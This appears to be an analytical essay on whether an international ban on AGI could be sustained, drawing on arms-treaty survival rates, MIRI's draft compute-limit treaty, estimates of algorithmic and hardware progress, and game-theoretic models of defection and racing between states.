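If one ignores the Soviet violations, the Biological Weapons Convention has the best record in the table, but that record covers only 51 years. For a record with no failures, statisticians estimate the highest yearly hazard consistent with it at 95% confidence by dividing three by the number of years. Here that gives 3/51, or about 5.9%. If the true hazard were that high, the treaty would still have had a 5% chance of keeping every member this long.

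Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess instead of an upper limit. It adds one imaginary withdrawal and one imaginary year without a withdrawal to the 51-year record, so the estimated chance of a first withdrawal next year is 1/(51+2), or about 1.9%. The rule assumes that every possible yearly chance of withdrawal was equally likely before seeing any evidence. Someone who began by expecting a low chance would get a lower figure.

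The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of three, and neither can support a claim about centuries. Showing with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a withdrawal. Under Laplace's rule, the convention has a 34% chance of keeping all its members for another century and a 5% chance of keeping them for another thousand years. These odds are better than a constant hazard of 1.9% a year would give, because the estimated hazard falls with each year that passes without a withdrawal. But it falls only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, which is too slow to leave any chance of the convention keeping all its members for ever.

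The landmine ban shows how such records can mislead. At the end of 2024 it had been in force for more than 25 years and no country had withdrawn. Laplace's rule would have put the chance of a first withdrawal in 2025 at about 4%. Three countries left in December 2025, and two more followed within weeks. One unlikely event does not refute a 4% forecast, but the rule counted each of the 25 years as a separate test, when for most of that time no member on Russia's border had felt threatened enough to want mines back. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed that for all five countries at once.

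### How AI compares with the earlier cases

The likeness between AI and the banned technologies matters more than another decade of data would. Here battleships stand for the treaties that restricted something governments badly wanted:

| | Germ weapons | Cloning and germline editing | Nuclear tests | Battleships | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low for nuclear powers, though Moscow disagreed | None | Low for countries with much test data | High | Probably very high |
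| Commercial value | None | Small so far | None | Small | Very high |
| Ease of detection | Hard | Hard until someone announces a birth | Easy above about half a kiloton | Easy | Large data centres are visible, but their use is not |
| Capable actors | Dozens of countries | Many laboratories and clinics | About nine countries | Five main powers | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, but probably more later |
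| Substitutes | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Embryo testing, donated eggs and sperm | Simulations and old test data | Cruisers, submarines and aircraft | Less capable AI, for some purposes |
| Is one breach decisive? | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the aim is that nobody ever builds AGI |

The bans on germ weapons, cloning and nuclear tests have lasted, but most governments had little use for what they gave up. AGI would be valuable to both armies and companies. In that respect it is more like battleships and missile defences, and the treaties on those lasted 13 and 30 years. The naval treaty also had advantages that an AI ban would lack. Battleships are hard to hide during construction, and every member saved money by not building more.

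The small number of developers is the most encouraging factor for supporters of an AI ban. Two governments could stop most of the leading work today, and agreements among a few parties are easier to negotiate and monitor. But the naval treaty had only five members, and one of them was able to end it. More countries will probably also become able to build AGI as computing gets cheaper.

A ban at the threshold of AGI might be less tempting to break, because people could still use weaker systems for medicine, programming and much else. Simulations similarly let the United States manage without nuclear tests. Whether weaker systems would satisfy governments depends on how much more AGI could do, and most people who want to build it expect the difference to be enormous.

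The last row matters most. Most people regard the NPT as a success because only a few countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers have built the bomb, but an AGI ban with the same record would have failed. The hazards calculated from treaty exits leave out secret violations and developers who never joined, so they are probably too low for an AI ban.

The high value of AGI would tempt governments less than the table implies if they firmly believed that whoever builds advanced AI may lose control of it and die along with everyone else. Many researchers think this, whereas a country that built more battleships expected to be safer. Finke suggests that governments which agreed to limit AI would probably fear it about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. That fear led countries to accept international inspections of a kind they had never allowed before.

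### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that hardened

Restraint on technology often starts as a temporary halt, and some of these halts ended within a few years. Biologists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules the next year. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017 after setting up a review process. Other halts became lasting bans, as happened with human cloning. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is sometimes counted among these because a partial ban followed in 1963, but the moratorium had collapsed in 1961.

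Nuclear power shows how a temporary halt can become a lasting one without anyone planning it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down its oldest reactors for three months. That suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor, and the last ones shut in 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but its nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules.

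A temporary halt on AI could drift in the same direction. The biologists could point to containment rules when they resumed work, but nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe. If governments required such proof before lifting a halt, they might extend it repeatedly. They might also hesitate to lift it because computing power had built up during the halt and could produce a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

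The nuclear examples are weaker evidence of permanence. Germany could close its reactors and import electricity from neighbours that kept theirs, and French or Chinese reactors did not defeat the purpose of the German policy. Such policies can also be reversed after decades. In 2025, Belgium repealed its 2003 law to phase out nuclear power.

Other writers have collected cases to show that useful technologies can be stopped. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, listed many in the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, including geoengineering, human genetic modification and some medical research. In one of these cases, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that countries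 have held back from promising technologies more often than people remember.

These cases are good evidence against the claim that any technology with large benefits must soon arrive. In several of Grace's examples, countries held back without a treaty, which suggests that shared caution among scientists and regulators can achieve some of what a treaty would. The cases are much weaker evidence that a ban could last indefinitely. Most are no more than a few decades old, and the strep A ban ended once regulators decided it was obsolete.

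### Did the survivors get picked because they survived?

Sceptics can object that people who study restraint choose cases where it worked. Suppose there were 20 treaties, each with a 5% yearly chance of losing its first member. Each would have only a 7% chance of keeping all its members for 51 years, but the chance that at least one did so would be 78%. Someone who wrote only about a treaty that survived would make this kind of agreement seem more durable than it is.

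The best remedy is to count failures and successes together, and to check whether a different list changes the answer. The table of eight treaties includes the landmine ban partly because its losses were in the news, which biases the estimate upwards, but removing it leaves the hazard at about 3% a year. Seven more arms treaties can also be added. No country has left the Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe, observation flights and cluster munitions have each ended or lost a member. The longer list has ten failures in about 440 treaty-years, or 2.3% a year.

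That estimate still rests on fewer independent cases than it seems, because six of the ten failures came between 2019 and 2026, as relations between Russia and the West broke down. A forecaster in 2018 would have counted four failures and put the hazard at little more than 1%. The rate depends heavily on relations between the great powers, and a ban meant to last for centuries would have to survive many periods when those relations were bad.

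Selection bias can also make restraint look rarer than it is. Historians write about technologies that people built, and a weapon that officials considered and dropped leaves few records. But it is often impossible to tell whether those officials held back on principle or just lost interest, so including the forgotten cases would not necessarily strengthen the argument for bans.

Past bans are also a biased sample. Governments mostly sign bans on things they can do without, so the surviving treaties largely cover easy cases, and AI would be a hard one. But the question here is how long an AI ban would last once adopted, and governments would adopt one only if something had frightened them enough to give up the military and commercial value of AGI. The risk of such a ban collapsing might therefore start lower than the technology's value suggests, though it would probably rise as the fear faded.

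## Could enforcement keep up with cheaper computing and better algorithms?

Inspectors could probably keep up for a few years by controlling chips alone, and for several decades if governments also stopped most AI research. They could keep up indefinitely only if that research ended almost completely, or if AGI turned out to need more computing power than anyone could hide from them. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability, so a limit that is strict at first will later be too loose, even if everyone obeys it.

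### What the MIRI draft would control

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025 combines limits on training, chips and research:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, monitoring and methods that inspectors accept |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
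| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Making AI chips | Authorities track every new chip |
| Research that leads towards ASI or would undermine inspections | Forbidden |

An H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and an H100-equivalent is the same computing power from any kind of chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the training limit below what recent models used because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce something dangerous. People could keep using existing models.

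Chips are the easiest part of AI development to police because they are expensive and specialised, a leading developer needs thousands of them, and few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would also have to find the chips already in use. New chips will soon outnumber these, but the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if they are a small share of the total. Inspectors would need continuous physical access at first, while engineers tried to develop tamper-resistant devices that could detect whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one.

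A country that openly broke the treaty could start training almost at once because the chips would still be in service. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, but they accept the shorter warning so that people can keep the benefits of existing AI.

### Why limits on chips would fail on their own

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think a ban would fail without it. Their main reason is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same ability with less training compute. They estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. The smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate, until home computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

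Algorithms also improve in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. If progress were steady, governments could at least see their limits becoming too loose, but they might not see a jump coming. Somebody might also find a way to build AI without deep learning, the technique of training large networks on data. If that method needed much less computing, thresholds based on today's methods would offer little protection.

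The draft would also allow only approved methods in monitored runs, so that models trained within the limit did not become more capable each year. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in one of these runs, they would have evidence of forbidden research.

### How fast the requirement is falling

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

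A more recent estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differed in size but shared a training recipe. Ability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Leading models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute could not explain, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

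That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50. The two older Llama families imply a factor of four or five, and the newest implies 20, a figure Ho and colleagues somewhat doubt. When they looked at the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable, their central estimate was 9. That may be the better guide for enforcement, since someone breaking a ban would want the most efficient methods. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher figure. A critic objected that it gives too much weight to models such as Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods.

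Companies' own accounts also suggest rapid progress. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new records. He credited fast algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude. When Anthropic supported a Californian AI law, it described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

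The disclosure worried some people who had hoped to enforce an agreement by monitoring chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for such plans, because it meant that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that the disclosure referred only to "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

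Some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Kaplan (2026) warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a limit based only on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, would miss these gains. Three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by limiting total training compute, but better reinforcement learning would still let developers train more capable models within the limit.

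Progress may also exceed past rates because AI now helps to improve AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold of progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Scher and colleagues had warned that if AI could do much of the work of AI research, it might find methods efficient enough to offset the limits on hardware, and governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. They designed their draft to avoid such controls, so a ban adopted at the end of 2026 would probably need stricter terms than the ones they proposed a year earlier.

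### How long sixteen chips would stay harmless

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the owner of 16 of them kept them running for a year at 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for training, they would perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

The largest cluster the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites could pass the 10²² FLOP threshold for monitoring in under three weeks, so the treaty would depend partly on the honesty of people who owned small clusters.

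Suppose that with today's methods a dangerous system, here meaning AGI, would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is an assumption, chosen as a round number near the compute of recent leading models, and nobody knows the true figure. It is 500 times what the 16 chips can perform in a year. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it comes within their reach after

T = ln(500) / ln(g) years

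More generally, T = ln(R/C) / ln(g), where R is the compute required today and C is what an unmonitored cluster can perform in a year. The table also shows what happens if the assumed requirement is ten times too high or a hundred times too low:

| Yearly reduction factor, g | If AGI needs 10²⁵ FLOP today | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 2.2 years | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
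| 3 (the older estimate) | 3.6 years | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 1.5 (research greatly slowed) | 9.6 years | 15 years | 27 years |
| 1.1 (research almost stopped) | 41 years | 65 years | 114 years |

The speed of research matters more than how much compute AGI initially needs. If AGI needs a hundred times more compute than assumed, a ban gains only 2.6 years at g = 6, but slowing research from g = 6 to g = 1.5 gains almost 12 years.

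Tightening the limit on chips would also gain little time. A limit of one H100 instead of 16 would add 2.5 years at g = 3 and 1.5 years at g = 6, but it would bring many university departments and small companies under inspection. The draft allows governments to lower the training threshold each year to match progress. At g = 3, however, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ within ten years, and 16 H100s could perform that much computation in 45 minutes.

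T is not a forecast of when a ban would fail, because the owner of a small cluster would also need training data, skilled staff and knowledge of the best methods, which researchers would presumably no longer publish. A small group might therefore still be unable to build advanced AI long after it could get enough computing power.

Governments could succeed much earlier, since a state could probably obtain far more than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues name countries outside their treaty and secret state-backed projects inside it as the two main threats to it. With a hundred times as many chips, the gap would be a factor of five, and better methods would close it in under a year at g = 6 or a year and a half at g = 3. Inspectors would have to stop such projects from the beginning. From roughly T, they would also have to worry about anyone with half a million dollars. The yearly risk of evasion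 grows with the number of possible violators, unless inspectors improve at least as quickly.

### What cheaper hardware changes

The draft limits computing power, so a better chip would not let its owner do more computing without inspection, but it would make the permitted amount cheaper. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the faster end of that range, a 32-fold gain per decade, as the standard pace of hardware improvement.

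At that pace, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $16,000 after ten years and $500 after twenty. If prices halved every three years instead, it would cost about $5,000 after twenty. A rule written for small data centres would by then apply to computers in people's homes, and enforcing it could mean monitoring whole populations.

Cheaper hardware could eventually defeat a ban even if all AI research stopped. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, someone with $500,000 could buy 500 times as much after 18 years. If it doubled every three years, that would take 27 years. Chip tracking is meant to prevent such purchases, so its success would matter more each year the ban lasted. Governments could also raise chip prices through taxes or limits on production, but ordinary progress would cancel a tenfold increase in seven to ten years.

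Enforcers would do better to stop chips from improving at all. That looks easier than stopping better algorithms, because advanced chips require enormous factories and specialised machines that few companies can build, whereas one person with a good idea can improve an algorithm. But phones, cars and scientific computers rely on many of the same advances, so a freeze would do harm far beyond AI. The MIRI draft calls for tracking chip production but not for freezing the technology.

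### Is there a minimum amount of computing?

The computing power needed to build AGI might stop falling before unmonitored clusters could supply it. Every method must need some minimum amount, and if the minimum for AGI were well above what people could own without inspection, small groups could never build it. Inspectors would then need to control only large clusters, which are easier to find.

The human brain gives a rough idea of where the limit might lie. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who reviewed the neuroscience in 2020, thought about 10¹⁵ operations per second were probably enough to match what a brain does. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so on this estimate a human education takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. Carlsmith was very uncertain and considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per second plausible, which would put the total between 10²² and 10²⁶.

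A minimum of 10²⁴ FLOP would not offer much protection. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in five years, so the limit would stop only violators unwilling to wait that long. The MIRI draft would also allow runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP at monitored sites. A minimum of 10²⁵ FLOP would be much more useful, since the same 16 chips would need 50 years, but a state with 1,600 chips could still finish in six months.

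The true minimum could be higher than the brain-based figure of 10²⁴, which leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a baby's brain before it began to learn. Engineers would need to replace what evolution supplied, though they could draw on existing models and the written record of human knowledge.

The minimum could also be lower. Evolution kept the brain to about 1.4 kilograms and some 12 watts, but it did not select for learning with as few operations as possible. A person also spends much of those 30 years asleep or doing things they already know how to do. The brain is therefore good evidence that human-level ability is possible with quite modest computing, but poor evidence that it needs that much. Anyone who relies on a minimum to make a ban permanent needs a different argument for it, and nobody seems to have a good one.

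### Would research slow down without large experiments?

The other way to make T infinite is to keep total progress below a factor of 500. As with the yearly risk of failure, the rate of progress would have to fall quickly. If methods improve sixfold in the first year, the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor would have to shrink by at least 29% every year after that, or by at least 18% if they improve threefold. If the logarithm shrank by 30% a year from the sixfold start, methods would be improving by only about 5% a year after a decade.

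A limit on computing might slow some algorithmic progress even without a ban on research. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the apparent progress in algorithms depended on increases in computing. They undid improvements to a small transformer one at a time, then together, and found that all the improvements they tested combined to reduce the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding other improvements from published work still left the total below a factor of 100, compared with the 22,000 that the 2024 paper estimated for 2012 to 2023.

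Most of the difference seems to come from methods that work better at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target performance rose. They extrapolated an advantage of 352-fold for the training runs of 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers, together with a better balance between model size and the amount of data, explained 88% of the progress they could account for, measured in logarithms. The progress they could account for was about 2.1-fold a year, which would give T = 8.4 years in the example.

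They conclude that limits on computing may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers confined to small experiments could not exploit methods that work well only at large scale. They might never discover such methods, because these can look mediocre or even harmful in small tests.

There are several reasons to discount this. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, or adjustable settings, whereas leading models have many billions. The analysis also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. The 2024 paper also tested whether progress changed how performance grows with scale, and found the effect negligible.

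In a year, sixteen H100s could perform about 15 times as many operations as the 2023 training runs in the extrapolation, so their owner could benefit from any method that had worked at that scale. The finding is reassuring only about future methods that need more computing than that.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that people may have developed methods suited to large computers because computers were growing. If so, a long ban would encourage the remaining researchers to look for methods that suit small computers, and nobody knows how much they would find.

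In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the correction is modest for the efficiency gains companies probably measure. If a company compares successive models a year apart, its computing has grown only a few-fold, so scale accounts for little of the measured gain. In Davidson's hypothetical example, holding computing fixed reduces a threefold yearly gain to 2.5-fold. That would lengthen T from 5.7 to 6.8 years. Davidson was writing about how fast AI could improve itself, but a ban would hold computing fixed in the same way. On this evidence, a cap on computing would probably extend a ban by several useful years but leave it far from permanent.

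### Could governments stop the research itself?

A direct ban on research has some practical advantages at first. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on where they worked. Nuclear and chemical weapons research provides some precedent. The ban would also exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars, which would give many researchers legal work.

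The number of people able to train large models would change over time, however. A new generation could learn from existing papers, and AI models still in use could help amateurs understand them. The number might still shrink as experts retired, because much of the practical knowledge about training large models is not written down.

Governments would also struggle to say what was forbidden. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define work that makes AI more capable, so that regulators could limit how much computing companies use for it. They prefer a broad definition that catches some harmless work, because companies could relabel their projects to escape a narrow one. They also treat work that uses little computing as negligible. That assumption is sensible for slowing a handful of companies over the next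 few years, but a permanent ban could fail because of an idea someone tested on a laptop.

Other plans for slowing AI leave similar gaps. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a temporary halt in which companies would have to use all their computing to serve customers. It acknowledges that people would still find ways to make models cheaper to run. That could make later training cheaper too, since reinforcement learning involves running a model on a great many tasks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping the share of computing spent on improving AI at 15% would delay an intelligence explosion (rapid self-improvement by AI) by a year. Larsen and Dean see that year mainly as time to set up something more durable.

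Even very effective suppression would be vulnerable to a single discovery. If governments held progress to 10% a year, 16 chips would be enough after 65 years in the example. An invention that saved as much computing as the transformer did, by the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, would shorten that by 21 years, and inspectors might not know anyone had made it.

Some of the best-known supporters of a ban do not expect to stop research for ever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" on a page titled *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think researchers would probably find much more efficient methods eventually, perhaps by studying existing models, and that a partial understanding would be enough to build powerful AI well before anyone could make it safe. They want a ban to last until biotechnology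 has produced people intelligent enough to work out how to make AI safe, which they suggest could take several decades. Enforcement over that period would still be hard, but it is arithmetically possible at g = 1.1.

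## Who would gain by breaking the ban?

A country that built AGI during a ban and kept control of it could gain far more than it lost by offending the other members. If it lost control, it might destroy itself along with everyone else. Whether governments would obey the ban out of self-interest therefore depends mainly on how likely they think they are to keep control of AGI, and on how many of them could try to build it.

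### When compliance pays

Game theorists often describe arms control as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each year, two countries decide whether to comply or to defect, which means breaking or leaving the agreement. A country gets T (temptation) in a year when it defects alone, R (reward) when both comply, and P (punishment) when both defect. T is larger than R, R is larger than P, and complying while the other defects is worst. In any single year, each country does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both comply.

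Suppose each country complies until the other defects, after which both defect for ever. Defection then pays T once and P in every later year. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff next year. Permanent compliance is worth R/(1−δ) and defection is worth T + δP/(1−δ), so compliance is stable if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With R = 3 and P = 1, a temptation of T = 10 requires a discount factor of at least 0.78. If T = 1,000, the minimum rises to 0.998, which means valuing a payoff 350 years away half as much as the same payoff today.

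Impatience is only one reason to discount the future. A government will also give less weight to the rewards of compliance if it expects the ban to collapse anyway, or if its leader expects to lose office:

| Reason for discounting | δ | Highest T at which compliance still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% yearly chance that the ban fails for other reasons | 0.99 | 201 |
| 3% yearly chance, roughly the rate for past arms treaties | 0.97 | 68 |
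| A leader who cares only about time in office and has a 15% yearly chance of losing it | 0.85 | 14 |

The first two rows assume a government that cares as much about the future as the present. They also imply that doubts about a ban can be self-fulfilling, because a government that expects the ban to fail has less to lose by breaking it first.

The dilemma also assumes that both sides prefer a ban to a race, which may not be true. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely earn 59 points each, and two who never do earn 68 each if they avoid disaster. Mutual restraint is therefore better only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Governments that came to think AGI fairly safe could agree to end the ban instead of cheating.

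### When nobody can punish the winner

Even these conditions may be too hopeful, because they assume that the victim of a defection can retaliate. A country can respond to a rival's extra missiles by building more of its own, but it might have no way to respond to an AGI that gave the rival lasting military dominance. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a writer who argues that if you lose, you "can't suddenly build your own in retaliation". If the defector's payoff stays above R in every later year, no discount factor is high enough to make compliance the better choice.

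Other members would then have to stop a defector before it finished building the banned AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges agreements by how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race. A defector has less to gain if inspectors can enforce the agreement within weeks than if it gets a year's head start.

Lasting dominance is far from certain, though. The owner of a human-level AI would still need factories, weapons and time. If rivals could copy the system within a year or two, T would be large but temporary, and the threat of retaliation would matter again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that states may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes a state's opponents more likely to race.

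### If the builder would lose as well

The temptation to break the ban shrinks quickly if governments fear losing control of AGI. Suppose controlled AGI has a payoff of 1,000 for its builder and losing control of it has a payoff of −10,000. The expected value of defecting then falls below R = 3 once the chance of losing control exceeds about 9%. If the payoff for losing control is only −1,000, the threshold rises to about 50%.

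Once T is below R, the countries face an assurance problem. Each wants to comply as long as the other does, so the main danger is mistrust. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence already has this form. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The paper replies that, if so, racing would also raise the risk of war between great powers, because rivals would have strong reason to stop the leader from finishing.

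Leaders of AI companies have described a similar problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. When the danger is high relative to the profits from going further, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. Both may race until disaster strikes if each would be slow to learn that the other had stopped, or if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops.

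*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that rivals may race however large the shared catastrophe. Racing makes sense if each side is sure the other will build AGI anyway, because holding back would not spare it the catastrophe. Members of a working ban would not start out believing this, but a credible rumour of cheating could convince them, and the ban might then collapse within months.

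Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for restraint to serve each state's interests. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In their model a state either pauses or races, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

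- Each state will keep to a mutual pause if a catastrophe would cost at least 1.6 times what a safe victory is worth.
- It will pause even while its rival races if the cost is at least 8.9 times.

Between those figures both restraint and racing are stable, so the outcome depends on trust.

A permanent ban would be somewhat harder to sustain than the pause that Roussel and colleagues describe. States that observe their pause can still win the contest safely, which limits what a state can gain by cheating. Under a permanent ban, a state that cheated alone would have no competitors. If that state were certain to win, and valued the ban half as much as a safe victory, the threshold for compliance would rise from 1.6 to 2.3.

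*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason why a ban is harder to sustain than a slowdown. It models two firms that can either race or advance only as fast as safety research allows. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the minimum danger needed to sustain restraint is proportional to 1 − g, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. When g is 0.9, firms give up little by waiting. As g approaches zero, which is closer to a permanent ban, the danger needed approaches ten times the level at 0.9.

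So the stability of a ban depends on what governments believe about danger and control, and those beliefs can change. A serious accident might convince a doubtful government to comply. But progress on alignment would weaken the ban, because T would again exceed R for a government confident that it could control AGI. Governments could also wrongly conclude that they could build AGI safely. If each of 20 governments had an independent 5% chance of making this mistake, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

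### Twenty governments instead of two

Most of these models have two players, but a permanent ban would have to restrain every country able to build AGI. If 20 states could do so, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of defecting in any year, the chance that at least one defected would be

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5% a year

| Capable states | Yearly chance that at least one defects | Chance that none defects in 50 years | Yearly risk each state must stay below for a 1% total |
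|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 61% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 22% | practically zero | 0.02% |

The 0.5% is only an illustration. Helfer's count of treaty exits implied very roughly 0.2% a year for each membership, which would give about a 4% chance each year that at least one of 20 states leaves. Assuming that states decide independently may overstate the total risk. If the same crises tempted every government at once, defections would fall in fewer years, and with perfect correlation the yearly risk would stay at 0.5% however many states there were. The real pattern would probably be somewhere in between. Small states may also be easier to deter, since the great powers could threaten them at little risk to themselves.

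Tax havens are a discouraging precedent for a moratorium. Most governments would benefit if every country taxed capital at a reasonable rate, but any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the others. Havens have survived repeated efforts to eliminate them, and some sceptics of an AI ban argue that a country would gain much more by breaking the ban to build AGI than by becoming a tax haven.

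The comparison with tax havens probably overstates how easily a small state could defect. A tax haven needs little more than a favourable law, whereas an AI haven would need chips that few companies make, at least until better algorithms made those chips unnecessary. Larger countries also tolerate tax havens partly because their own companies and rich citizens use them. They would be less tolerant of a country whose AI might kill everyone. But if they thought its AGI would be safe and profitable, some might invest in it instead.

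The economist Scott Barrett, who studies environmental agreements, calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his 1994 model, treaties with many members could meet this condition only when cooperation achieved little more than countries would achieve alone. This suggests that a ban requiring great sacrifice would be hard to sustain. Barrett's later work on global public goods is more encouraging. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did least, so each government had good reason to finish the job once all the others had. An AGI ban also depends on its weakest member, but a government might hope to gain by breaking it, whereas no government hoped to gain by keeping smallpox in its population.

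If one state broke the ban, the resulting race could be more dangerous than the one the ban had stopped. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each competitor has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a competitor down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the leader's capability is 0.6, its rival's is 0.5 and the rival takes no precautions, the leader has to keep its safety below 0.1 to win, which leaves at least a 90% chance of disaster.

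Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more competitors tend to make an AI race more dangerous, and that knowing how far rivals have got can do the same. Fudenberg and Koh found that openness makes restraint easier. The results are compatible because competitors in the first model choose once and cannot react to one another, while firms in the second can punish a rival they see accelerating. Inspections would therefore help a ban only if its members could act on what the inspectors found.

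### The country in second place

China's obvious objection to a ban is that it might lock in an American lead. When an American at a meeting in Beijing mentioned the decade of nuclear diplomacy that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column in Townhall.

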